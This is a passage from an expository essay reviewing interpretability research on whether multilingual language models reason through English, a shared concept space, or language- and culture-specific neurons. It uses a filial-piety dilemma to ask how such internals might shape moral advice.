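The overlap was small in the first and last layers and larger in the middle. It was larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the proportion of shared features was more than twice that of the smaller model. Claude wrote the translations, though, and a translation keeps the topics and assumptions of the original. The overlap might have been smaller for paragraphs that Chinese authors had written for Chinese readers.

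Lindsey and colleagues take a middle position on whether the model thinks in English. They find "genuinely multilingual features", especially in the middle layers, but English is the default when the model turns those features into words, and other languages have to override it. The features for largeness are connected more strongly to "large" and "big" than to their French or Chinese equivalents, which depend more on extra language-specific features. An English quotation mark promotes "large" mainly by suppressing other features that would have inhibited it.

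### Neurons that every language needs

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, looked for the shared part in a different way, by removing pieces of the network. Their study covers 20 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They define a neuron more broadly than usual, as one row or column of a parameter matrix, and they count it as active on a sentence if setting it to zero changes the model's output embedding by more than a threshold:

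*‖output with the neuron − output without it‖ ≥ σ*

A neuron is related to a language if it passes this test on all the sample sentences in that language. The researchers used 1,000 sentences from web text for each of six languages: English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. They call a neuron "shared" if it is related to all six, and "exclusive" to French, say, if it is related to French but not to all six. The two groups each make up roughly 0.3 per cent of the network.

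The researchers then switched the groups off and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Switching off an equal number of random neurons made little difference, while switching off either of the two groups did severe damage. To compare them, the researchers divided the damage by the number of neurons:

*importance = (rise in perplexity per shared neuron) ÷ (rise in perplexity per exclusive neuron)*

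In older models such as Llama-1 and the Qwen1.5 series, the two kinds of neuron mattered about equally. In the newer Qwen2.5 series, losing the shared neurons often did several orders of magnitude more damage than losing the exclusive ones, and it affected every language. The ratio of shared to exclusive neurons also rose from one generation of a model series to the next, along with scores on multilingual tests (average correlation 0.92). Chen and colleagues conclude that newer models have developed a language-independent core that supports abstract thought.

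The trend matters because much of the evidence for an English pivot comes from Llama-2. But the test can't distinguish a neutral core from an English one. If a model handled Thai and Swahili by way of English, its English-processing neurons would be necessary for Thai and Swahili too, so they would all count as shared. The word "exclusive" is also misleading. Under the paper's formula, a neuron that is necessary for five of the languages but not for Swahili counts as exclusive to each of the five. A neuron could also be necessary in every language without taking part in thought, merely because it keeps the hidden states within their normal range.

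A training experiment gives this interpretation some independent support. If an advanced model's shared core is already well developed, training its exclusive neurons should help more than training its shared ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, training only the exclusive neurons on general text raised the average score on multilingual school mathematics problems by 4.0 points, while training random neurons lowered it by 0.6. In Llama-3.2-3B, where Chen and colleagues expected the shared neurons to have more room for improvement, training those helped most, raising the average by 5.7 points. Scores for individual languages are noisy, however. Training random neurons in Llama-3.2-3B raised its German score by 6.0 points.

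### Does the pivot have to be English?

The developers of the models discussed so far had already chosen the mix of training languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models, which let them test separately whether a pivot forms and whether it is English. They use "pivot language" to mean the shared representation itself, which is not a language anyone speaks.

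They trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90, 70, 50 or 20 per cent of the text, and the other four languages split the rest equally, so in the last mixture no language dominated. The tokenizer came from equal amounts of all five languages, which removes some of the unfairness that complicated the Llama-2 results. The researchers then trained cross-layer transcoders like Anthropic's and gave each feature a multilingual score, the entropy of its activity across languages:

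*H = −Σ p(language) · log p(language)*

Here *p(language)* is that language's share of the text sequences on which the feature is active. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores log 5, the maximum.

In the 12-layer models, the score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end, whatever the share of English. The middle layers were therefore shared across languages even in the balanced mixture, where English had no advantage in quantity. In some cases, even the model trained on 90 per cent English didn't use a cluster of English features in its late layers. The circuits for determiners remained largely language-specific, which is consistent with what Schut and colleagues had found for grammatical words.

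The claims about English changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version reports "strong evidence for pivot language representations" and no systematic bias towards English representations, and presents its results as a challenge to the view that models think in English. The February 2026 version is more cautious. It reports that a model trained without any English still formed a shared space, which is the clearest evidence that a pivot doesn't need English, but it also describes English as a "convergence point". Together, the versions support the claim that a shared space forms even without English, but not the claim that English has no special place in that space once a model has seen a lot of it.

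The models are also very small. The 12-layer ones have about 178 million parameters, roughly 40 to 400 times fewer than the open-weight models in most of this research. Harrasse and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but not in their own 4-layer models, where the score stayed about the same throughout. The pattern seems to require some depth, and these results don't show what happens at the scale of a large commercial model.

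One failure they traced shows that a model can have a concept but not use it in every language. In the model trained on 90 per cent English, a cluster of features for men and women helped complete "the opposite of 'men' is" in most languages, but was absent when the prompt was in Arabic. The cluster appeared in Arabic when English made up only 50 per cent of the training text. When the researchers added the missing cluster by hand, the 90 per cent model gave the right Arabic answer.

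The shared space also develops gradually during training. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) examined BLOOM, a family of multilingual models whose developers published copies from different stages of training. Early in training, a probe could easily identify a text's language from any layer. By step 400,000 this had become harder, particularly in the first and middle layers. Over the same period, the neurons that best predicted a given concept, such as "house" or "earthquake", became more alike across languages.

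One possible explanation for the shared space is compression. A network with limited room starts with separate encodings for "house", "casa" and "Haus", then merges them to save space. If so, larger models should share less because they have more room, yet Anthropic found more sharing in the larger of two Claude models. Compression alone doesn't explain that result. Perhaps larger models also learn better abstractions. Models may share grammar across languages too. In *The Same But Different* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues found signs that models use the same circuit for grammatical processes that English and Chinese have in common.

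### Moral concepts pooled from all the training text

If concepts belong to no language, the concept of duty that the man with the ageing father activates is neither Chinese nor English. The model has built it from every text that mentions duty in any language. As a rough picture,

*associations of "duty" ≈ Σ (language's share of the text × associations of "duty" in that language)*

On this view, the model doesn't need an English stage. But Llama-2's training text contained about 690 times as much English as Chinese, so the man would get a concept made mostly from what people write about duty in English. Dumas and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that Western cultural biases "may propagate through the shared concept space".

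The formula is only an illustration, since training doesn't average texts this way. A small body of Chinese text could have more influence than its share if it contains patterns that English lacks. Harrasse and colleagues found Arabic features in their balanced mixture that connect *qalb* ("heart") with its older sense of change or transformation, so associations from one language can survive in a model that shares most of its middle layers across languages.

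Pooling would also mean that changes in one language spread to the others. Training on more Chinese text about family duty would alter the model's advice in English, and tuning in English would alter its advice in Chinese. The second effect has some support. Dumas and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety tuning on English data alone carried over to other languages, which a shared representation would explain. But Schut and colleagues found a higher rate of vulgar words for Dutch in Llama-3.1-70B, which suggests that safety tuning doesn't carry over completely.

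If a model's concept of duty is fully pooled across languages, the man should also get the same advice whichever language he uses. If he gets different advice in Chinese and in English, either something language-specific is contributing or the model isn't connecting one of the languages to the shared concept, as with "men" in Arabic. The second problem could be worst for small languages. Their speakers might ask a question that involves loyalty or shame and get an answer that overlooks it, although the same model would have considered it in English.

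None of these experiments used a moral concept, however. Computing value vectors in several languages could test whether "duty" is in the shared part, as "book" and "small" seem to be.

### A shared space can still be tilted

Defenders of the English-centred view can accept the results of all these interventions and reply that languages may share a space that is not neutral between them. Much of the evidence for sharing fits this reply. Claude 3.5 Haiku has multilingual features, but English is its default output. When Riemenschneider and Frank used Spanish text to find the neurons for a concept and then activated them, BLOOM wrote about the concept in English. They take this as a sign that the neurons encode meaning independently of language, but it also shows that the model defaults to English. In Schut and colleagues' experiments, steering vectors made from English sentences generally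 worked best, as we would expect if the shared directions lay closer to English.

A model can have two kinds of bias, which matter differently for values. One is towards English words. In Claude, for example, the concept of largeness connects more strongly to "large" than to its equivalents in other languages, which makes the model more likely to answer in English. This bias need not change what the model advises the man to do.

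The other is towards English meanings, where a concept has the boundaries and associations of the English word. This is the kind that could make an answer written in Chinese Anglophone in content, and these experiments hardly test for it, because most of the concepts they use translate neatly. Riemenschneider and Frank machine-translated sentences that were originally in English. Dumas and colleagues took the concepts for their definition test from a list of basic English words for things that can be drawn. With such materials, a space organised by English categories would look much the same as a neutral one.

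A better test would use concepts that English divides up differently or barely has. *Xiào* is a candidate, since few English speakers would use the phrase "filial piety" about their own parents. When the man asks his question, the model might represent *xiào* in full and use it, or it might reduce it to something like respect for one's parents, which would oblige him to do much less.

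## The view that language-specific and culture-specific parts do much of the work

On the third view, a model has parts used mainly for one language or culture, and these parts strongly influence its answers. One of them could represent a concept such as *xiào*, which a model would learn mainly from Chinese text.

People who hold this view can accept that a shared region exists. They can point to neurons whose removal damages one language and leaves most others intact, Japanese models whose middle layers decode as Japanese, and neurons that matter more for questions about Mexico than for questions about China.

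### Finding the neurons that belong to a language

The usual method comes from Tang and colleagues, who published it in 2024. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, set it out before adapting it to cultures. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text through a model in each of six languages and recorded how often each neuron was active, meaning that its activation was above zero:

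*p(language) = share of that language's tokens on which the neuron is active*

They then divided the six values by their sum, so that the results add up to 1, and computed the entropy, which Harrasse and colleagues also used to score features.

A neuron that is active on 60 per cent of Chinese tokens and 1 per cent of the tokens in each of the other five languages has an entropy of about 0.4. A neuron that is equally active in all six languages has an entropy of log 6, or about 1.8, however active it is. The method keeps the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided they are active often enough in at least one language.

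A neuron with low entropy may serve two or three languages rather than only one. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs’ Multilingual Capabilities?*, therefore counted the languages in which each selected neuron was highly active. They call a neuron language-specific if it is highly active in one language, and language-related if it is highly active in several but not all. They tested the distinction on a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for mathematics, using school problems in ten languages.

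Switching off only the strictly specific neurons lowered accuracy in the matching language by 22 percentage points for Thai and 9 for Bengali, but by 6 or less for the other eight languages. When the researchers also switched off the language-related neurons, accuracy fell by 53 points for Japanese, 52 for Thai, 42 for Russian and 38 for Chinese, but by only 4 for Spanish, 2 for Swahili and 1 for English.

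These results support a weaker version of the third view, in which groups of languages share parts that other languages don't use. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, switching off the neurons related to one language sometimes lowered scores in others, although they write that it has no significant impact on other languages. Switching off the neurons for Japanese lowered the Chinese score by 23 points and the Thai score by 29. Switching off those for Bengali lowered the Thai score more than the Bengali score.

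It is also unclear whether the neurons help the model solve Japanese problems or only help it write the solutions in Japanese. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the model wrote in the right language, so a model that solved a Japanese problem but replied in English would have failed. This could have happened, because in an experiment mentioned earlier, setting a model's Chinese-specific neurons to zero made it answer in English.

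### Moving into and out of the shared region

Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, suggest that some of these neurons move a hidden state from a region specific to its language into a shared region, and that others move it back out. They studied three 32-layer models in Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian.

They first plotted the hidden states of parallel questions in these languages and English. In Llama-3-8B, the languages formed separate clusters in the early layers, came together towards the middle and separated again at the end. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never fully merged with it.

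A neuron can move a hidden state because of how a feed-forward block works. Each neuron has a fixed vector, and the block adds up these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. Tezuka and Inoue scored each neuron by whether its own contribution brings the state closer to a target:

*score = average over sentences of [closeness(h + a·v, C) − closeness(h, C)]*

Here *h* is the hidden state just before the feed-forward block, *a* is the neuron's activation, *v* is its vector, and *C* is the centre of the target region. Closeness is cosine similarity. They searched layers 1 to 20 for neurons that move states into the shared region, which they call Type-1, and computed *C* from English sentences and their translations. They searched layers 21 to 32 for neurons that move states out again, called Type-2, and used the centre of the language in question as *C*.

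They then switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring Type-1 neurons for each language, about 0.2 per cent of the network. In the middle layers, a sentence's hidden state is normally much closer to its translation's than to an unrelated sentence's. Without these neurons, most of that difference disappeared for Japanese, and it shrank less for Dutch and Italian. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

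The model also got worse at factual questions. The figures below are for questions that Llama-3-8B had originally answered at least fairly well. The score measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and 1 is a perfect match.

| | Japanese | Dutch | Korean | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the model intact | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change without Type-1 neurons | −0.15 | −0.41 | −0.06 | −0.49 |
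| Change without random neurons | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

The neurons clearly matter for some languages, but the pattern is odd. Tezuka and Inoue attribute the smaller effect on Dutch and Italian hidden states to these languages already lying close to the shared region. If so, Dutch and Italian should depend least on the neurons, yet their answers worsened most. Perhaps some of these neurons do more than move hidden states toward the shared region.

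If the hypothesis is right, it limits what language-specific neurons can explain. Type-2 neurons tend to be specific to a language, especially for Japanese and Korean, but their role is to turn a result into output. Type-1 neurons mostly aren't specific, and the Dutch and Italian sets overlap heavily. The language-specific parts would then do much of the conversion into output but have little effect on its content. The experiment also can't show whether the shared region is English or neutral, because Tezuka and Inoue calculate *C* on the assumption that the region centres on English.

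### What Japanese training changes

If a model's internal language comes from its training, a model trained on more Japanese text should have more Japanese in its middle layers. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng et al., 2024) tested this with three 13-billion-parameter models. Llama-2 was trained on almost no Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 with further training, mostly in Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

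They adapted the word tasks from the original Llama-2 study, using 166 words. Since many Japanese words take several tokens, they used the logit lens to find each token's probability in turn and multiplied the probabilities. When the output was Japanese, the middle layers gave the following results.

| Model | Training text | Latent language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 2,000 billion tokens, 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
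| Swallow | Llama-2 plus 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese, 10% English | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens, 50% English, 50% Japanese | Mostly Japanese |

In LLM-jp, English almost disappeared from the middle layers when the model repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences, so not every multilingual model has to work through English. Swallow's additional training was only a twentieth the size of Llama-2's original training, but it still added a second latent language.

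Zhong and colleagues then had the models produce French and Chinese, which made up little of either Japanese-trained model's training data. Llama-2 continued to use English. LLM-jp leaned towards English when writing French and towards Japanese when writing Chinese, and the researchers conclude that models tend to use the latent language closest to the output language. In one task, however, Swallow showed more Japanese when translating into French than into Chinese.

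Characters shared between Chinese and Japanese may partly explain the Chinese result. The researchers chose words that are written differently in the two languages, but in their example, "principle" is "原則" in Japanese and "原则" in Chinese. Only the second character differs, so if the model splits the word by character, the first token in the lens's output could belong to either language.

Another of their experiments suggests that language takes up only a small part of the hidden state. For 30 words in Swallow, they subtracted the layer 26 hidden state, where the lens usually shows English, from the layer 40 state, where it shows Japanese. They added the average difference to layer 26 states, and the lens then showed Japanese words with the same meanings. Only a few of the 5,120 dimensions changed much. This fits a shared meaning with a language label attached better than it fits a separate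 Japanese store of concepts.

### The month when school starts

The language that a lens shows can change without changing the model's answer. Zhong and colleagues therefore wrote a small set of questions whose answers differ between cultures, and looked at what the middle layers contained. The question they present in detail, written in Japanese, is which month the new school term starts in Japan. The right answer is April, while the usual answer for the United States would be September.

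Llama-2's middle layers favoured "September" or "nine", and "four" (for April) appeared only in later layers. In Swallow, "nine" was the top reading only at layer 36 of 40. In LLM-jp, "nine" didn't appear, although a few unrelated numbers did in the early layers.

This goes further than finding "flower" inside a French-to-Chinese translation, because "flower" means the same as the Chinese word, while "September" is a different, American answer. If the same thing happened with the ageing father, the middle layers might favour the advice that a man's life is his own, and later layers might replace it with advice to go home.

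But the model's final answer was April, so the Anglophone content in its middle layers didn't carry through to the output. The model may have retrieved the American date first and then corrected it. Or "September" may be the month most strongly associated with the start of school in its training text, and it led until the model had taken the word "Japan" into account. Zhong and colleagues only read the layers. Removing the "September" direction from the middle layers and checking whether the answer changed would help distinguish these explanations. A school calendar is also a convention that people can look up, so it is easier to correct than a judgment about what a son owes.

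### Several latent languages in Aya-23

LLM-jp was trained mainly on two languages. Aya-23 was trained on a balanced mixture of many more, so it is a better test of whether multilingual models still work through one language. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) compared the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23 with Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained mainly on English, and with a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model adapted to Chinese. They used the logit lens on 54 translation tasks and added up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages.

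When Aya-23 translated from English into Chinese, Japanese words appeared in layers 20 to 27. In Llama-3.1, almost all the words were English until the last layers. In the Chinese-adapted model, Chinese was dominant in most layers. Across all the tasks, Aya-23 and Llama-3.1 differed significantly in how strongly they activated eight of the 13 languages.

The output language also mattered more than the input language. Making a language the output changed how strongly it appeared inside the models for 12 of the 13 languages, while making it the input did so for seven. We would expect this if much of what the lens detects is preparation for writing.

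English was still the most active language in Aya-23, and Trinley and colleagues say their hypothesis of several internal languages is only partly supported. They also acknowledge some remaining overlap between Japanese and Chinese tokens, so a token identified as Japanese while the model is producing Chinese could sometimes be a Chinese word that the two languages share.

Their neuron results are harder to use as evidence for this view. They found neurons concentrated in layers 27 to 31 and at first call them language-specific. But the test distinguished texts that mix two languages from texts that don't, and they say in their limitations section that "code-mixing neurons" would be a better name.

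### Separating a culture from its language

A model could use Japanese in its middle layers without making value judgments typical of Japanese culture. People in Britain and India may write in the same language and disagree about family duty, so the third view needs parts of the model that respond to a culture and not just to its language. Namazifard and Galke looked for such parts with the same entropy method, but applied it to cultures instead of languages.

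For this, they built MUREL, a collection of 69 datasets with 85.2 million tokens in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. It includes proverbs, idioms, fairy tales, poetry, examples of politeness, statements of social norms and survey items on values. They rewrote some survey questions as statements, such as "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" (family is important in my life).

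They selected the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy across the six cultures, then subtracted those that the Wikipedia test had identified as specific to the culture's language:

*pure culture neurons = culture-specific neurons − language-specific neurons*

In four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, an average of 56.7 per cent of the culture-specific neurons remained after the subtraction. Most of these "pure" neurons were in the upper layers. Switching off a culture's neurons made the model worse at predicting that culture's text but had little effect on its predictions for the other five. The pure neurons accounted for about 76 per cent of this decline, and switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

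The subtraction may not remove every neuron that responds to language rather than culture. Wikipedia articles have a fairly uniform style, while MUREL contains slang, dialect and verse. A neuron that responds to informal German could therefore be missing from the Wikipedia list but stand out on MUREL, and it would be counted as a neuron for German culture. The researchers measured only perplexity, which would rise when such a neuron was removed even if it had nothing to do with German values.

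Namazifard and Galke also report that no pure neuron was shared by all six cultures, and take this as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. But the method almost guarantees that result, because a neuron equally active on text from all six cultures has the highest possible entropy and the search would exclude it.

### Neurons that help answer questions about a culture

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, searched for neurons that help a model answer cultural questions correctly. Being active on cultural text wasn't enough. They estimated each neuron's effect on the probability of the right answer:

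*score = activation × (change in the right answer's probability per unit of activation)*

This approximates how much the probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. Testing every neuron separately would be too slow, since Gemma-3-12B alone has over a million in the parts examined.

The study used English multiple-choice questions about food, work and sport in 16 places, such as what British preschool children commonly eat as a snack. Two controls removed neurons that might score well for the wrong reasons. One showed the answer choices without the question, to exclude neurons that only handle the format. The other was a reading test in which the answer is a country named in the passage, to exclude neurons that only track country names.

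The search found culture-general neurons, which help with questions about many cultures, and culture-specific neurons, which help with questions about one country much more than with questions about the average country. Both groups were mainly in the feed-forward blocks of the early and middle layers.

Yamamoto and colleagues then switched off the culture-general neurons in six models. They tested everyday knowledge with questions about education, family and holidays, topics they hadn't used in the search. To test knowledge of values, they told each model to answer survey questions as a person from a given country and compared its answers with the majority answer there. The table gives the scores out of 100.

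| Model | Everyday knowledge, intact | Culture-general neurons off | Country's values, intact | Culture-general neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 64.2 | 37.9 | 64.1 | 58.5 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61.4 | 40.0 | 64.5 | 61.0 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.0 | 35.8 | 65.2 | 60.7 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 | 32.2 | 64.1 | 51.7 | 61.6 |
| Phi-4 | 63.9 | 35.1 | 65.0 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
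| Falcon3-10B | 58.0 | 35.5 | 58.0 | 59.2 | 57.4 |

The loss of everyday knowledge was large in every model. It also appeared in short-answer questions in local languages, where Gemma-3-12B fell from 51.1 to 42.8 per cent. The effect on values was much less consistent. It was statistically significant in only three models (Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B), and the score rose in two of the others. Guessing would score about 50 on the values test, so even the intact models showed only modest knowledge of what people in each country value.

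Llama's score on values fell the most, but the same intervention also cut its score on general commonsense questions from 76.7 to 52.0, so the intervention probably damaged more than cultural understanding. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B lost about 5 and 7 points on the commonsense test. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that some of the test's questions are cultural, including one about the island country where ferrets are popular.

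The culture-specific neurons support the third view more directly. Switching off the Mexican ones harmed the model's answers to questions about Mexico most, followed on average by those about Spain. This is good evidence that a model uses partly different neurons for different countries. But the researchers found no clear pattern on a test of whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country, and they conclude that these neurons capture less about etiquette and values. The evidence for culture-specific parts is therefore weaker for norms than for topics such as snacks.

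Yamamoto and colleagues also tried to repeat Namazifard and Galke's experiment on Gemma-3-12B and could not. The subtraction left only 60 neurons for Danish culture and 80 for German. Switching off the pure neurons for any culture had little effect on perplexity, and they suspect that most of the original culture neurons were language neurons. They used a version of the model with additional tuning, so this wasn't an exact repeat.

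The two teams disagree about where culture neurons are, but they may have found different kinds of neuron. An upper-layer neuron that is active on Persian text may be helping to choose Persian words, while a middle-layer neuron that raises the probability of the right answer about Iran is more likely to be processing meaning. The second kind is more relevant to moral content, and it is found in the layers where the other two views place the shared or English-centred space.

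### From a damaged answer to a stored norm

Suppose researchers switch off the China-specific neurons and the model stops advising the man to go home. This would show that the answer depended on those neurons, but not that the researchers had removed the norm of filial piety, which could be elsewhere in the model.

The neurons might have passed on the information that the family is Chinese to later layers, which then applied a norm stored elsewhere. The control with country names makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because copying "China" from a passage is easier than working out what it implies for a family. The neurons might also have helped the model process a word in the question. Or damaging them might have made the model give its default advice, which would look like the loss of a Chinese norm if that default is American.

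Individual neurons don't seem to hold a country's outlook either. The highest-scoring neuron for Iran in Gemma-3-12B helped with only 38 per cent of the questions about Iran that Yamamoto and colleagues examined. They interpret such neurons as carrying particular pieces of knowledge rather than switching the model into an Iranian mode.

Removal can also mislead in the other direction, because if a model stores a norm in several places, switching off one of them may change nothing. Predicting what most people in a country would say is also different from giving advice. A model could correctly predict that most Chinese respondents think children should look after their parents, and still advise the man to stay where he is.

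Copying neurons' activations into another run would be more convincing than removing the neurons. Researchers could record the China-specific neurons while the model reads the dilemma in Chinese, then copy their activations into a run on the same dilemma in English, with no country named. If this moved the advice towards going home, and copying random neurons or ones that only signal "China" did not, there would be good reason to think that the China-specific neurons carry something of the norm. The studies of language and culture neurons described here mostly set neurons to zero. Work on value-specific neurons in English and Chinese comes closer, because it starts from values rather than languages or countries.

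## Whether the probes reveal the language a model works in

The three views first disagree about how to interpret a logit lens reading, such as the English "flower" found inside Llama-2. If the lens measures the language a model works in, other reasonable methods should give the same result. Bayazit and colleagues tested this by applying several probes to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages, and found that the result depends heavily on the probe.

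There is no correct answer to compare the probes with, because nobody can observe a latent language directly. Each probe gives an estimate *q*, a list of probabilities for the candidate languages that adds up to 1. For a state in the middle of a Turkish prompt, one probe might give 70 per cent English and 30 per cent Turkish, and another the reverse.

### Three ways to read one hidden state

Bayazit and colleagues identified the language of logit-lens readings in two ways. When they knew the right answer, as in translating a single word, they added up the probabilities of the answer's possible first tokens in each language, as the original Llama-2 study did, and then divided each sum by the total for all the candidate languages. Open-ended text has no single right answer, so they generated short continuations from a middle layer and ran them through GlotLID, a program that identifies languages.

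The tuned lens changes the hidden state before decoding it:

*h → Ah + b*

Each layer has its own matrix *A* and list of numbers *b*. Training adjusts them until the result is as close as possible to the hidden state after the model's last layer. Bayazit and colleagues trained their tuned lenses on web text, with equal numbers of examples from 27 languages.

The Gaussian-mixture probe doesn't use the model's vocabulary at all. For each layer, the researchers collected hidden states from up to 100 prompts in each language. They compressed these with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the states vary most, and kept enough directions to cover 98 per cent of the variation. They then fitted a Gaussian distribution to each language's states, which amounts to drawing a cloud around them. For a new hidden state *h*,

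*q(language) = density of that language's cloud at h ÷ sum of the densities of all the clouds at h*

A lens measures which words a hidden state is close to producing, while the mixture probe measures which language's prompts usually lead to similar hidden states.

Two of the measures that Bayazit and colleagues calculated at each layer are

*pivot rate = prompts whose most probable latent language differs from the task's language ÷ all prompts*

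*agreement = prompts for which two probes give the same most probable language ÷ all prompts*

A pivot in this sense can be to a language other than English, and the most probable language may lead by only a tiny margin. In their analysis of training, the researchers therefore counted only pivots to a language with a probability of at least 0.6. Pivot rates were generally higher with 21 candidate languages than with nine, so rates from studies with different candidate lists aren't directly comparable.

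### An illustration with two numbers

Two probes can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first stands for the concept of a flower, and the second marks the output as Chinese. The unembedding matrix has two rows, "flower" = (2, 0) and "花" = (1, 2). To get a word's score, we multiply each number in its row by the matching number in the hidden state and add the results.

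| Hidden state | Score for "flower" | Score for "花" | Logit-lens reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: (3, 0) | 3 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 6 | 3 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 3 | English, about 95% |
| Late layer: (3, 3) | 3 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 6 | 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 9 | Chinese, about 95% |

The middle state contains only the concept. The lens still gives English because the row for "flower" is closer to the concept than the row for "花" is. English words have this same advantage in Wendler and colleagues' globe picture of Llama-2. If we swapped the two rows, the lens would give Chinese for the same state.

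Suppose also that English, Chinese and French prompts about flowers all lead to (3, 0) in the middle layer. The three clouds then coincide, so the mixture probe gives each language an equal share of one third, while the lens gives 95 per cent English. Both results correctly describe the same two numbers.

Probability cut-offs can widen the gap. Trinley and colleagues ignored probabilities below 0.1 in their lens readings of Aya-23 to reduce false matches. In this example, the same threshold would remove the remaining 5 per cent of Chinese and make the middle state look entirely English.

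The example doesn't show that real models have a neutral concept in the middle. The first number could just as well stand for a flower with all the associations of the English word, and the lens would give the same reading.

### What the probes find in four models

Developers rarely publish their full mix of training languages, so Bayazit and colleagues ranked models by their accuracy on INCLUDE, a set of questions covering 44 language groups. The lens results below come from translation tasks that don't involve English for Llama-2 and Aya-23, open-ended INCLUDE prompts for Llama-3.1, and both for Apertus, an open multilingual model. All the mixture-probe results come from non-English INCLUDE prompts.

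| Model | INCLUDE accuracy | Logit lens | Gaussian-mixture probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | English often stays strong across layers | Pivots to English and to other languages |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | Less English than Llama-2 | A marked but temporary rise in pivots to English |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.9% | Strong English | The prompt's language is already ahead of English |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | Little English, and the target language rises earlier | Little English, and pivots almost entirely to other languages |

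In the translation tasks, the English share is highest in Llama-2, lower in Aya-23 and lowest in Apertus, as we would expect if English readings come from unbalanced training. But multilingual ability doesn't determine the share by itself. Llama-3.1 scores higher than Aya-23, yet its lens readings still contain a lot of English.

The two methods also differ most clearly in Llama-3.1, especially between half and three-quarters of the way through the layers, where the lens favours English and the mixture probe favours the language of the prompt. This difference affects the evidence for the English-centred view, because Schut and colleagues used lens readings to count words "routed through English" in a larger Llama-3.1 model. A geometric count might have been much lower.

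Aya-23 is better evidence for that view. The mixture probe doesn't use the unembedding matrix, so the advantage of English words in the vocabulary can't explain Aya-23's pivots to English. But the probe has to divide its probability among the candidate languages, even for a state that resembles none of them closely. If the states from English prompts are more spread out than the others, the probe could assign many of these ambiguous states to English.

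In OLMo-2, a model trained mainly on English, the mixture probe confidently assigns each hidden state to a single language in nearly all layers. Bayazit and colleagues take this as a sign that the model keeps languages in separate regions. But the lens still shows an English bias, so OLMo-2 could be cited as evidence for either the English-centred view or language-specific processing, depending on the probe.

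Results for questions in science, social science, and arts and humanities changed in much the same way across the layers. The researchers did not test moral judgments separately.

### How the readings change during training

Bayazit and colleagues compared published copies of OLMo-2 and Apertus from different stages of training, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens. In OLMo-2, the mixture probe separated the languages confidently from the earliest copy onward. The lens readings settled after the first 20 to 30 per cent of training, and confident pivots then slowly became more common. In Apertus, the results of both probes changed sharply between about 20 and 40 per cent of training. After that, the leading language had a probability of about 0.9 in the late layers.

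The two probes rarely gave the same leading language at any stage, particularly in Apertus. Their results can differ even though both give English little probability in the finished model, because a low probability for English doesn't determine which other language leads. On some prompts, the mixture probe gave Apertus a leading language that was neither English nor the language of the prompt.

Bayazit and colleagues also expected instruction tuning to increase the share of English, because tuning data is often less multilingual than the original training text, but they found little systematic change. Developers could therefore use instruction tuning to change a model's moral advice substantially without changing the latent language that these probes detect.

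### How a fitted lens can hide the detour

On open-ended prompts, the tuned lens showed much less English than the logit lens and more of the prompt's language. This could mean that the English was never important, but the lens's training would produce the same result even if the model did pass through English. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason.

Adding a third number to the illustration shows how the tuned lens's training hides a detour. This number records that the answer should be in Chinese. Both vocabulary rows have a 0 in this place, so it doesn't affect the logit lens's reading. The middle state becomes (3, 0, 1), and the logit lens still gives 95 per cent English. In training, the tuned lens learns that such states end up as (3, 3, 1). It can reproduce this by adding three times the third number to the second, which makes its reading of the middle state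 95 per cent Chinese. That reading describes the final state, which the model hasn't yet reached.

The tuned lens is still informative. Bayazit and colleagues trained theirs on equal numbers of examples from 27 languages, so a lens that always shifted its output towards one language would do worse on the other 26. If the lens's output at a middle layer is in the right language, the state there probably already contains some information about which language that is.

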